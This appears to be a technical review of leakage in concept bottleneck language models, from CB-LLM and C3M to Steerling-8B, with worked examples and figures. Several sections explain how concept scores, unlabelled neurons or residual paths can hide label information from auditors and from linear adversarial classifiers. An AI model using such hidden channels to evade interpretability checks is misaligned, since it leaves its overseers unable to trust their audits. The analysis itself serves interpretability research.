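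The bottleneck reduced accuracy only slightly on sentiment, which divides naturally into separate judgements on aspects such as food and service. The drop was much larger on fake news, where accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 95.0% for the fine-tuned GPT-3.5. Ludan and colleagues suggest that some concepts in fake news detection depend on one another. For example, whether a claim is factual may depend on when someone made it, and a linear layer can't represent that dependence.

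GPT-4's parameters never change during this process, so it can't learn to hide extra information in its answers, and scores with only three possible values could carry little of it anyway. But the search favors any concept that improves predictions, and no concept improves them more than one that restates the label. Three of the researchers checked the concepts for six datasets and judged that 15% performed the task directly and 25% repeated other concepts. On the Yelp reviews, the error fell sharply when the search found "customer recommendation", which is close to asking for the rating itself.

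Like any hard detector, GPT-4 can still leak information through its mistakes when the label predictor trains on its outputs. For the average concept, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 82% of the time on restaurant reviews but only 57% of the time on fake news, partly because it reported fact-check results without access to any outside source. If GPT-4 tends to answer "passes fact checking" for articles that merely sound professional, the linear layer will learn to use that tendency, and people reading the scores will wrongly think the articles were fact-checked.

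Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, use a more careful search. Their method, BC-LLM, keeps a short list of questions, usually about five, and repeatedly tries to replace one of them. The language model proposes replacements after seeing a summary of about half the data, and the other half tests the proposals. In its simplest form, the method accepts a new list with probability

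α = min( 1, p(held-out labels | new list) / p(held-out labels | old list) )

where each p is the probability that a model with that list assigns to the held-out labels. If the new list makes them half as probable as the old one did, the method accepts it half the time. Accepting some worse lists keeps the search from settling too early, and the collection of accepted lists shows how certain the choice is.

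Feng and colleagues tested whether the search finds the right concepts by simulating outcomes for real clinical notes. The outcomes depended on five facts in each note, such as whether the patient smoked or was retired. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted as well as a model that received the true concepts. BC-LLM also added concepts from clinical notes to a hospital's model for predicting readmission after heart failure. This raised the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted above one who was not, from 0.60 to 0.64. Four clinicians rated the relevance of the new concepts at 2.5 out of 3 on average, and concepts from other methods at 2.1 at most.

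The paper warns that soft scores can leak information, especially when the concept scorer and label predictor are trained jointly. BC-LLM therefore never trains the two together, but it lets the language model give a probability when it is uncertain.

Feng and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the search converges on the concepts whose values predict the labels most accurately, even if the language model's initial suggestions are poor. A question whose answers amount to a guess at the label would meet that criterion very well, so the theorem does not rule out the fault that Ludan and colleagues found in 15% of their concepts.

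### A trained concept layer with partly human labels

Asking a large model several questions about every new text is slow and expensive. C3M, the method in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, uses ChatGPT only to prepare the training data. A smaller language model then learns to produce the concept values itself.

C3M starts with a few concepts that people have defined and labelled, such as acting and storyline for film reviews. ChatGPT suggests more, such as the soundtrack, and labels each training text "positive", "negative" or "unknown" on every concept that lacks a human label. Because ChatGPT's labels contain errors, C3M trains on mixtures of examples. For instance, it might combine 80% of one review's hidden state with 20% of another's, and mix their concept labels and ratings in the same proportions. This discourages the model from fitting any single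 wrong label too closely.

On restaurant reviews with the added concepts, an ordinary RoBERTa classifier predicted the rating with 73.1% accuracy. A concept bottleneck without mixing reached 69.9%, and C3M reached 72.9%. Mixing also raised concept accuracy from 91.5% to 96.3%.

C3M has both features that make leakage easy. It trains concepts and ratings jointly because, in the researchers' comparison, this gave better scores on both than independent or sequential training. They attribute the gain to concept values that are "better aligned with the task labels", a description that would also fit concept values that have absorbed information about the label.

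The rating predictor also takes graded activations as input, not the three-valued concepts that a user sees. To correct a concept, the system has to convert "negative", "unknown" and "positive" into the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the activations from training. Correcting the concepts improved the predicted ratings substantially, which shows that the predictor uses them, but it may also use other information.

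### Similarity scores and a correction that uses the label

Labelling every concept in every text with a language model is impractical for large datasets. DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, has 560,000 training texts, so labelling each for 476 concepts would require about 267 million queries. The classification version of CB-LLM, from *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, avoids these queries in five steps.

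1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class separately. For AG News, a set of news stories in the classes World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech, this produced 216 concepts.
2. A sentence embedding model, which gives passages with similar meanings similar vectors, converts every concept and every text into a vector. The score of concept c_i for text x is the product of the two vectors, S_i(x) = E(c_i) · E(x).
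3. A correction changes these scores with the help of the class labels.
4. A pretrained language model with a new concept layer learns to reproduce the corrected scores.
5. The system sets negative concept values to zero and trains a linear layer to predict the class from the rest. A penalty on the weights pushes most of them to zero, so each class depends on fewer concepts.

The correction in step 3 has a large effect on accuracy:

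| Model | Film reviews (SST2) | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without correction | 0.9012 | 0.9312 | 0.9009 | 0.9831 |
| CB-LLM with correction | 0.9407 | 0.9806 | 0.9453 | 0.9928 |
| ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.9462 | 0.9778 | 0.9508 | 0.9917 |

On AG News, the correction closes nearly nine tenths of the gap to the ordinary model. The paper presents it as a way of fixing inaccurate concept scores. Its formula is

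corrected S_i(x) = S_i(x) if S_i(x) > 0 and M(c_i) = y, and 0 otherwise

where y is the text's class label and M(c_i) is the class for which ChatGPT listed the concept. The formula has a consequence that the paper does not discuss. If a concept belongs to any class other than y, its corrected score is zero, whatever the text says. Every score above zero therefore belongs to a concept from the correct class, so a single one is enough to identify the label. Unless all the scores are zero, H(y | corrected scores) = 0. In other words, the training targets for the concept layer contain the class label in full. With four equally common classes, that is two bits.

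For example, an annotator could reasonably file the invented news story "The football club filed for bankruptcy after its main sponsor withdrew" under Sports or Business.

| Concept | Class | Similarity | Target if label is Sports | Target if label is Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a team's season | Sports | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| an athlete's career | Sports | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| a company in financial trouble | Business | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
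| a merger or takeover | Business | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The story is the same in both cases, but every target changes with the label. A high score for "a company in financial trouble" now means that the text resembles this description and belongs to the Business class. A score of zero could mean that the concept is absent or that the story belongs to another class. If the model classified this story as Sports, an auditor might see no sign of financial trouble in the concept layer and conclude that the model had missed the bankruptcy.

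New texts have no labels, so the correction applies only during training. But to reproduce the corrected targets, the language model has to infer the class before it produces the concept scores. The final layer can then infer the class from which group of concepts is active. CB-LLM trains its two stages in sequence, which normally keeps the label away from the concept predictor, but here the label enters through the targets.

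The correction often improves the scores. Sentence embeddings place opposites such as "clever humor" and "lack of humor" close together because they are about the same subject, and the label usually shows which one applies. The correction is more likely to do harm when a concept can legitimately occur in several classes, as in the bankruptcy story.

Two later comparisons fit this reading. *Gated Concept Adapters* reports concept purity on AG News, which is how closely concepts align with particular classes. CB-LLM scored 0.82, and the other methods scored between 0.39 and 0.51. Some of this difference would exist even without the correction, because ChatGPT wrote CB-LLM's concepts separately for each class.

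In the other comparison, *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) converted CB-LLM's concept scores to present or absent and compared them with labels from a 9-billion-parameter language model. With BERT as the underlying model, CB-LLM classified the genre of film synopses with 91.4% accuracy, but its concept F₁ score was only 29.8%. CB-LLM never trains on present-or-absent labels, so the test puts it at a disadvantage. Even so, it classified genre accurately without concept values that closely matched the language model's labels.

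### What the human ratings and the removal test show

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* includes two human evaluations. In one, crowd workers rated how well a concept matched the texts that activated it most strongly, on a scale from 1 to 5. CB-LLM with the correction averaged 4.12, while a baseline that combined ideas from Text Bottleneck Models and C3M averaged 2.75. In the other, workers compared explanations from the two models and preferred CB-LLM's in half of the cases.

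The baseline was at a disadvantage because its concept labels covered only 1,000 texts per dataset. The rating task also can't reveal the problem with the correction, because workers saw only texts with high scores, which do tend to mention the concept. To notice the suppressed scores, they would have had to see texts that mention a concept but belong to another class. The workers also didn't compare the model with and without the correction.

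The paper also tests what happens when a user removes a concept. The researchers deleted "overpriced" from the model for Yelp reviews, reasoning that people in different places disagree about what counts as expensive. This changed 2,726 test predictions from negative to positive. A separate language model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, classified 2,162 of those reviews (79%) as strongly implying that something was overpriced. When the researchers removed "unappetizing food", 370 predictions changed, and 313 of those reviews (85%) matched the concept.

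So the removed concepts had a real effect, mostly on relevant reviews. But about a fifth of the reviews affected by the first removal did not clearly complain about the price. Their "overpriced" scores may have reflected general dissatisfaction, or one of the two models may have misread them. The 79% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of all negative reviews complain about prices. And the test doesn't show that the model stopped using price, because other concepts for negative reviews, such as poor value, could still carry the same information.

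### Searching for a complete list of concepts

A list of several hundred concepts is hard to read, but omitting an important concept encourages leakage. Bhan and colleagues designed CT-CBM to find a short but sufficient list. A language model extracts the topics of each training text, and a clustering step merges similar ones, so "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" both become "supernatural entities". The method then ranks the concepts by how much an existing classifier relies on them and how easily a simple detector can find them in the classifier's hidden states. It starts with enough concepts to cover at least 99% of the training texts and adds more in rounds.

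During training, a residual connection links the hidden state directly to the class scores, bypassing the concept layer. It can carry information that the concepts lack, which should make the concept scores less likely to encode that information. When the model performs at least 95% as well without the connection as with it, the method treats the concept list as complete and removes the connection, so the finished classifier has no path around the concept layer.

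With BERT on AG News, CT-CBM needed 12 concepts to reach 90.6% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for the unrestricted classifier. Its concept F₁ score was 74.5%, against 68.8% for C3M and 56.0% for CB-LLM, each with 41 concepts. The accuracy gap was larger on medical abstracts, where a supposedly complete list of 15 concepts gave 56.7%, compared with 62.7% for the unrestricted classifier.

Leakage can make the search stop before the list of concepts is complete. Completeness is a property of the true concepts, but the stopping rule is based on performance with the learned scores, which are graded and, in the experiments, were trained jointly with the classifier. If these scores absorb extra information about the label, the model will do well without the residual connection and the search will stop early. One of the paper's examples suggests that some scores carry more information than their names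 imply. Changing the word "stock" to "man" in a news story switched the prediction from Business to Sport, and the concept behind the new prediction was "Acronyms/initials".

The researchers' claims about leakage became more modest between versions. The first, *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), states that the residual connection "addresses" leakage and lists this as an advantage over C3M and CB-LLM. The later version drops that row from its comparison table and describes the connection as a way to "mitigate" leakage. The stopping rule also changed. The first version tracked the residual connection's share of the influence on the class scores:

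share = |r| / ( |r| + Σ_j |a_j|·|ĉ_j| )

where r is the contribution of the residual connection to a class and a_j is the weight of concept score ĉ_j. The search ended when a moving average of this share stopped falling. The share also falls when concept scores take over information that the residual connection used to carry, so this rule had the same weakness.

### Concept layers at several depths

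The designs above place all their concepts in one layer near the output. *Gated Concept Adapters* instead attaches a small module to each of several layers in a language model. At every token, the module converts the hidden state into a set of concept values, and a gate multiplies each value by a number between 0 and 1. The module then averages the values over the text, giving more weight to some tokens than others. For each class k, the model combines the averages c^(ℓ) from the different layers ℓ and computes

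score_k = w_k · Σ_ℓ a_kℓ c^(ℓ) + b_k

where a_kℓ is the weight that class k gives to layer ℓ. The ordinary hidden states continue from layer to layer as before, so concepts don't restrict the model's internal computation. But the final classifier receives only concept values.

These concepts are learned during training, not chosen in advance. Training favors sparse values with little overlap, but no human annotation ties them to a meaning. Afterward, two language models each propose a name for every value based on the phrases and examples that activate it, and a third chooses between the proposals.

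The loss in accuracy varies by task. On a dataset with 28 emotion labels, the F₁ score averaged over labels was 0.459 with the concept modules, compared with 0.523 for an ordinary RoBERTa. Adding the modules to an already trained and frozen classifier instead raised the score to 0.509. For detecting toxic comments, the scores were close, at 0.708 with the modules and 0.716 for RoBERTa. A version of Qwen, an open-weight language model, filled in a missing verb from its full vocabulary correctly 50.8% of the time with the modules and 52.7% without. On average, about 546 of the 768 concept values were active, far too many for a person to read.

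To check that the classifier uses its concepts, the researchers set the ten values that most supported an emotion label to zero. This lowered the label's predicted probability by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.001 for ten values chosen at random. But the drop was larger, 0.37, in a control model trained without any of the rewards for concept-like structure. The test therefore shows which values affect the prediction, whether or not they have a clear meaning, and the researchers are careful to interpret it that way.

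Information can pass through such a layer unnoticed. In an experiment on toxicity, replacing one identity group with another in a comment changed the model's toxicity score by an average of 0.45 logits. After the researchers trained a small set of multipliers on the concept values, the average change fell to 0.24 and F₁ fell by one point. Some of the concept values evidently contained information about identity. The researchers did not select or name any identity concepts for this step, so the correction worked without showing where that information was.

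### Which of the papers measured leakage

None of the papers on these six designs reports CTL, ICL or a similar estimate of leaked information among its main results. Ludan and colleagues come closest by counting the concepts that restate the label, but this assesses the concepts' wording, not the extra information in the scores. The others report accuracy, agreement on concepts, human ratings or the effects of interventions.

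CTL and ICL date from 2025, so the earliest of these papers could not have used them. Researchers could now compute both for several of the text designs. The restaurant reviews in C3M's experiments have human labels for food and service, and Feng and colleagues know the exact rule behind their simulated clinical outcomes. Gated concept adapters are harder to measure because their concepts have no true values to compare with the learned ones.

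Replacing the concepts with random strings, as Tapli and colleagues did, would be a simpler test because it requires no annotation. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that image classifiers built on random words perform far better than chance, even when only a few concepts can contribute to each prediction. A sparse final layer like CB-LLM's therefore does not rule out leakage.

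CB-LLM's correction formula suggests that targets built from random words could reveal the label as completely as the original targets do. If someone assigned random words to the four classes of AG News, the correction would still set the score of every word from the wrong classes to zero. The targets would then reveal the label whenever a story had a positive similarity with at least one word from its own class.

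## How is a concept layer built into a model that writes text?

A model that writes text must choose among roughly 100,000 tokens at every position, while a text classifier chooses among only a few labels. Suppose the only concepts are the four news classes of AG News, each with a hard value of 0 or 1. The concept layer then has at most 16 states, so a model that predicted from it alone could produce at most 16 different next-token distributions. After the words "The keeper saved a penalty in the 89th", the layer would indicate Sports, as it would almost everywhere else in a match report, so the model would give "minute" the same probability here as at those other positions.

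A longer list of concepts would help, but the model would also need concepts for grammar, spelling, names and the exact words so far. Soft scores would remove the limit of 16 states, but only if the model encoded the rest of the sentence in their decimal places, which is leakage. Designers of models that write text therefore add a side channel for everything the named concepts don't cover.

Koh and colleagues' warning about side channels applies to every model with an extra path around its concept layer. If that path also carries a concept, changing the concept's value in the layer may not change the text.

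### From image generators to proteins

In *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) placed a concept layer in the middle of a generator. They tried this with generative adversarial networks, variational autoencoders and diffusion models, all common in image work. They added a concept loss and an orthogonality loss to the generator's usual loss. The orthogonality loss discourages the unlabelled part of the layer from repeating the named concepts.

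*Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* (Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) applies the design to proteins, which a language model can treat as text with one letter per amino acid. The model predicts letters that have been hidden in a sequence. Its 718 concepts are properties of the whole protein, such as its electric charge or biological function. A small network estimates the concepts from a single summary vector for the sequence, then multiplies each estimate by a vector learned for that concept. These products form the known part of the layer, which is the same at every position. A second network produces the unknown part, with a separate vector for each position. A linear layer then computes each letter's score from both parts.

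The unknown part is necessary in this layout because the model would otherwise have to make the same prediction for every hidden letter in a protein.

The orthogonality loss reduces the cosine similarity between the known and unknown parts, which is zero when the two vectors are at right angles. According to the paper, this "encourages, but does not guarantee, disentanglement". For example, suppose the known part is (1, 0) for positively charged proteins and (−1, 0) for negatively charged ones, while the unknown part is (0, 1) and (0, −1), respectively. The two parts are always at right angles, so the loss is at its minimum, but each part still reveals the protein's charge.

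Ismail and colleagues trained models with 24 million to 3 billion parameters. They measured quality by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On 10,000 antibodies, the largest model reached 2.50, compared with 3.01 for ESM2, a standard protein model of the same size. The concept layer's effect on perplexity is harder to judge. Among models with 150 million parameters trained on the same data, the bottleneck model reached 3.20 and two models without a bottleneck reached 2.62 and 2.74, but those two also received some true concept values as input.

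To test control, the researchers hid 5% of a protein's letters, changed one concept value and let the model fill in the gaps. The property nearly always moved in the intended direction, and the average change was three times as large as in the other two models. When the researchers tried to change two properties at once, both moved in the intended direction 94% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. The unknown part evidently did not control these properties completely.

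The linear layer also makes it possible to spot a concept that the output doesn't use, because its weights are close to zero. In one deliberately faulty version, the researchers scaled the values for aromaticity (the share of certain ring-shaped amino acids) so badly that the model couldn't learn it. The weights from aromaticity to the letters were all close to zero, and changing its value had no effect on the protein. Large weights are less informative, because the unknown part may contain the same property. The paper lists this among its limitations, describing the unknown part as unavoidable and noting that it can retain some concept information.

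### Unlabelled neurons and an adversarial classifier

The text-generating version of CB-LLM, from *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, starts from Llama 3 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta. At each token, a concept layer and a layer of unlabelled neurons both receive the hidden state, and a linear layer computes the next-token scores from their combined output. The concepts are the class labels of the four datasets used in the classification experiments, so a model has at most 14 concepts, the number of classes in DBpedia.

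With so few concepts, nearly everything the model needs has to come from the unlabelled neurons, and the topic can come from them too. To discourage the unlabelled neurons from encoding the topic, the researchers added a linear classifier that predicts the concept from those neurons. Training adjusts the classifier to predict correctly, and at the same time adjusts the unlabelled neurons so that the classifier gives every concept the same probability. This is adversarial training, since the two goals conflict. The finished model doesn't use the classifier.

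The researchers compared models trained with and without this classifier. To compute the steering score, they set the neuron for one class to 100 and the other concept neurons to 0, then had the model write 100-token passages without a prompt. A separate classifier judged whether each passage belonged to the chosen class.

| Dataset | Concept accuracy, without | Concept accuracy, with | Steering score, without | Steering score, with |
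|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 96.8% | 96.4% | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Yelp | 98.3% | 98.6% | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| AG News | 94.2% | 94.4% | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| DBpedia | 99.3% | 99.2% | 0.21 | 0.76 |

Without adversarial training, the concept neurons on DBpedia identified a text's topic correctly 99.3% of the time, but setting them by hand produced the chosen topic in only about a fifth of the passages. Accurate detection is therefore weak evidence that the model's output depends on the concept. The paper describes the scores without adversarial training as close to random generation. This slightly understates the neurons' influence, since choosing at random among equally common classes would give 0.25 on AG News and 0.07 on DBpedia.

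Better steering modestly reduced fluency on three of the datasets, as measured by the perplexity that the original Llama 3 assigned to the generated passages. Perplexity rose from 17.9 to 18.3 on AG News and from 35.1 to 37.6 on DBpedia, but it nearly doubled on the film reviews, from 59 to 116.

A linear classifier can fail even when the unlabelled neurons contain information about the topic. Like CTL and ICL, it can miss information encoded in whether two neurons' levels match or differ. Suppose two of the neurons, a and b, are each +1 or −1 equally often, and match in sports stories but differ in business stories. The best a linear classifier can do is give each topic a probability of 50% every time, which is the outcome the adversarial training rewards.

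The layer that computes the next-token scores is also linear, but it has a separate score for every token, and this lets it use the code. Consider four tokens with these scores:

| Token | Score | Neurons match, both +1 | Neurons differ, a = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| goal | 3(a + b) | 6 | 0 |
| referee | −3(a + b) | −6 | 0 |
| profit | 3(a − b) | 0 | 6 |
| shares | 3(b − a) | 0 | −6 |

Softmax gives more than 99% of the probability to the two sports words when the neurons match, and to the business words when they differ. The unlabelled neurons could therefore determine the topic of the text even though the classifier had failed completely. The improved steering scores suggest that the concept neurons control the topic of most passages, but a code in the unlabelled neurons could still have some effect.

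The adversarial classifier may also fail because the neurons it is adjusting to keep changing during training. An auditor could check for this by training a new classifier, preferably non-linear, on the finished model's unlabelled neurons. The method also removes only listed concepts. In the AG News model, for example, the unlabelled neurons can freely encode whether a business story is hostile to the company it describes.

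The researchers also built a chatbot with four concept neurons. Two indicate whether a user's request is benign or harmful, and the other two steer the response towards benign or toxic text. Detection was 99.96% accurate, and steering succeeded in 91% of cases. Because detection and steering use different neurons, correctly identifying a harmful request does not by itself show what will determine the reply.

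### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs scaled up the division into known and unknown parts in a language model with 8 billion parameters. Its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (February 2026), presents the model as the first that can trace any token it generates to its input, to concepts a person can understand, and to its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the full design.

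Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model that writes text in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts completely masked. The model repeatedly fills in the position where it is most confident, using the rest of the block and all earlier blocks.

No existing list of concepts was large enough, so the researchers used language models to tag millions of documents and merged the tags into 33,732 concepts. They then trained a classifier to label about 11 billion chunks of training text with these concepts. To check the concepts, they took 100 of them and showed people the most characteristic words for each, without naming the concept. In 55% of responses, people judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% they judged the words incoherent.

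The concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output matrix. At each position, it converts the hidden state h, a vector of 4,096 numbers, into an activation between 0 and 1 for every known concept (k_i) and every unknown concept (u_j). There are 101,196 unknown concepts, three times as many as known ones. Each concept also has a learned vector, K_i or U_j. The module then computes

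k̂ = Σ_i k_i K_i  (known part)

û = Σ_j u_j U_j  (unknown part)

ε = h − k̂ − û  (residual)

and passes their sum, h̄ = k̂ + û + ε, to the output matrix. The matrix has one row W_y for each token y, and the score of y is the product of h̄ with that row:

score_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

The known part of the score splits into one term, k_i (K_i·W_y), for each concept. An auditor can therefore calculate, without approximation, how much each named concept raised or lowered a token's score and how much came from the unknown concepts and the residual.

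### Four losses and teacher forcing

The researchers trained the transformer and the concept module together with four losses, all with equal weight:

- The language-modelling loss measures errors in predicting masked tokens from h̄.
- The concept loss compares the known activations with the concept labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, so the loss uses 1 − Π_t (1 − k_t), the probability that the concept occurs at least once, where k_t is its activation at token t. Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens give 0.64.
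- The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between û and h − k̂_true, where k̂_true is the sum of the vectors for the labelled concepts.
- The independence loss penalises covariance between k̂ and û, meaning any tendency of their coordinates to rise and fall together.

Each of the last three losses leaves room for information that the concept names don't describe. The concept loss is the same whether the activations in a chunk are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 or 0, 0 and 0.64. This lets the model learn where in the chunk a concept occurs, but nothing checks that the placement reflects only the concept. The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to carry everything that the labelled concepts leave out, so a low reconstruction loss means that the unknown part carries nearly all of it. The independence loss detects only linear relationships, so it can also miss the code that defeats CB-LLM's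 classifier.

Madsen and colleagues warn that the language-modelling loss can cause leakage. As in other jointly trained bottlenecks, this loss can push the concept estimates to encode other information that helps predict the token. Independent training avoids this problem. Steerling-8B uses a partial version of independent training called teacher forcing, in which the training procedure sometimes replaces k̂ with k̂_true, with a certain probability, before predicting the token.

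This probability starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 by the middle of pretraining. It falls to 0 during a further 150 billion tokens of training and stays there during instruction tuning. The finished model has no labels to rely on, so it has to learn to use its own estimates. But the protection against leakage therefore weakens during training and is absent at the end.

The researchers tested the schedule in a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model. A language model rated, from 1 to 5, how well each concept's name matched the tokens that the concept promotes most strongly. When the probability of teacher forcing never fell below 0.5, the average rating reached about 3.7. When it fell to 0 during pretraining, the rating stalled near 2.6, though performance on language tasks was the same. Teacher forcing evidently helped keep the concept vectors close to their names. The test doesn't measure how much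 extra information the activations carry.

A similar substitution replaces the unknown part, û, with h − k̂_true. The two replacements add up to exactly h, so a token prediction that uses both doesn't have to pass through the model's own concept estimates.

### A layer whose output equals its input

The definition of the residual has a simple consequence. Substituting it into the formula for h̄ gives

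h̄ = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

The concept module passes on the hidden state h unchanged. Every token score is therefore h·W_y, and removing the module from the finished model would not change it.

An invented two-dimensional example shows what this means for an auditor. Let h = (3, 1), and let the output row for the token "goal" be (1, 2), so the score for "goal" is 3 + 2 = 5. The table compares a plausible estimate of the known concepts with a badly wrong one.

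| Part | Plausible vector | Contribution to score | Wrong vector | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| known | (2, 0) | 2.0 | (−4, 7) | 10.0 |
| unknown | (0.5, 0.8) | 2.1 | (0.5, 0.8) | 2.1 |
| residual | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.9 | (6.5, −6.8) | −7.1 |
| total | (3, 1) | 5.0 | (3, 1) | 5.0 |

The prediction is identical in both cases because the residual cancels any error in the other parts. The layer therefore accounts for the prediction without restricting it. Information missing from the concept layer can always reach the answer through the residual in Steerling-8B, whereas in an ordinary concept bottleneck it can't affect the answer.

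A large residual is at least visible, and the training procedure is designed to keep it small. Besides using the reconstruction loss, it randomly drops some of the residual, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% afterwards, so that predictions rely more on the known and unknown concepts. This means h̄ can differ from h during training, but the two are exactly equal in the finished model, where nothing is dropped.

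The split also doesn't show whether the concepts' names are accurate. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept named "sports" that also encodes information about gender. The calculation would still give the concept's exact effect on every token, but a reader would misunderstand the cause of that effect. They count this as leakage and state that their guarantee covers specific questions about the model, not every part of its computation.

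### Changing concepts by hand

If someone changes the activation of known concept c by Δ and holds the unknown part and the residual fixed, the score of token y changes by exactly Δ(K_c·W_y). Recalculating the residual from its definition would cancel the change.

In practice, the researchers steer the model by adding the concept's vector to the hidden states in several transformer layers before the concept module, so that the change can spread through the rest of the computation. To suppress a concept, they subtract its vector from those hidden states and lower the scores of tokens that the concept promotes. They don't adjust the scores of tokens with a negative connection to the concept, because simple subtraction would raise those scores. When they subtracted a concept about publishing, for instance, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely.

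After pretraining, roughly a third of the concepts stayed inactive no matter how strongly the researchers added the corresponding vectors. The model had not been trained with this kind of intervention, so the researchers included short training phases in which they injected a concept and rewarded the model for activating it and for favouring words that express it.

A language model scored passages from 0 to 2 on how clearly they expressed a chosen concept and on how well they read. The averages for 72 concepts were:

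| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| no steering, after pretraining | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| describing the concept in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| steering, after the further training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering produced the concept more clearly than prompting did, but the text read much worse. This shows that a concept's vector can strongly influence the output, but not how much the model relies on that concept without steering.

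### Why the residual stayed

An earlier version of the design had no residual. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a module that passed only k̂ + û to the output matrix, so every prediction had to go through known or unknown concepts. This restricted the model only loosely, because the unknown concepts could still carry almost any information.

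For the 2026 paper, the researchers compared versions of the smaller test model with and without the residual. Validation loss was higher throughout training without it. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage from four options, was about 31% without the residual and 36% with it. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the model's improvement over guessing. The researchers didn't know how the gap would grow in a larger model and kept the residual.

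Part of this loss of accuracy may come from how the researchers stored the unknown concept vectors. To save memory, they compressed the table of these vectors, which would otherwise have been about 15 times as large. The compression confines every possible û to 256 of the 4,096 dimensions, so without a residual, the known concepts alone would have to supply everything in the other dimensions. In a separate test, a model with an uncompressed table depended less on its residual. Removing the residual might therefore reduce accuracy less in such a model, though the paper doesn't report that combination.

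The finished model performs about as well as some older open models of similar size and clearly worse than others. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks before instruction tuning and six after.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
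| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

These figures don't isolate the concept module's effect on ability, because the other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power and with different data and methods. When Madsen and colleagues compared smaller models trained with and without the module, they found that it reduced performance modestly and that the reduction did not grow with scale. The finished module passes on h unchanged, so it blocks no information when the model is in use, and any loss of ability must come from its effect on training.

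### How much the unknown concepts could carry

After pretraining, the researchers limited the module to the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones at each position. A person who wants to explain one token score then has at most 160 concept contributions to read, plus the residual. But the selection itself can encode a great deal. The number of ways to choose 128 of 101,196 unknown concepts is so large that one choice can carry up to

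log₂ C(101,196, 128) ≈ 1,412 bits

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Steerling-8B has a vocabulary of 100,281 tokens, so naming one token takes log₂ 100,281 ≈ 16.6 bits. In principle, the choice of unknown concepts at a single position could spell out about 85 tokens. The choice of known concepts could carry another 364 bits, and the strengths of the selected concepts could add more.

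The choice of 128 concepts could encode at most 1,412 bits, and only if every combination were equally likely, which is implausible if related concepts tend to occur together. This upper bound is not evidence that Steerling-8B hides information in the choice. The unknown concepts also have to represent ordinary things such as grammar and word choice, and the model needs more information to produce probabilities for the whole vocabulary than to name one token.

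The concept module comes after the transformer layers, so its output affects only the token scores at one position. A message hidden in the unknown concepts could therefore influence the rest of the text only through the token that the model chooses there. The transformer layers can still pass information between positions through attention, and the module neither restricts nor displays that information.

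## Does leakage in concept layers grow with model size and training?

A stronger network could plausibly leak more, because training rewards any concept score that helps the final prediction, and a stronger network can infer more about the answer and encode more of it in the same score. It could also leak less, because it estimates the named concepts more accurately, so extra information in the scores would improve the final prediction less.

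The restaurant reviews show how each could happen. Suppose again that the only concept is "mentions the weather", which is unrelated to whether a review is favourable. The first stage can leak only what it has inferred about the reviewer's opinion, so leakage can grow with ability. A prediction that is right 60% of the time carries 0.03 bits about the label, one that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits, and one that is always right carries a full bit. Now suppose that the concept is "praises the food" and that it holds for exactly the favourable reviews. A detector that is right 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label, which leaked information could remove. At 99%, only 0.08 bits remain, so leakage could add much less.

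The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the concept list is complete. Detecting the listed concepts better doesn't supply information that the list omits, and a stronger network is better able to supply that information some other way. Graded scores leave room for this, and Cagliyan and colleagues call them a high-bandwidth channel for leakage. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reports that Sawada and Nakamura blamed leakage on concept layers that are too small for the features a network extracts. Hidden states usually get wider as language models grow, so this mismatch gets worse if the concept list stays the same. Sawada and Nakamura's remedy was to add unlabelled concepts, as Steerling-8B does with its unknown concepts.

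Experiments on small networks haven't settled whether leakage grows with model size, because the effect depended on the architecture and on whether width or depth increased. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) measured locality leakage, in which a concept's score responds to parts of the input unrelated to the concept. Among simple fully connected networks, wider ones leaked more but deeper ones generally leaked less, possibly because information gets stuck between narrow layers. Among convolutional networks, a common design for images, deeper ones leaked more.

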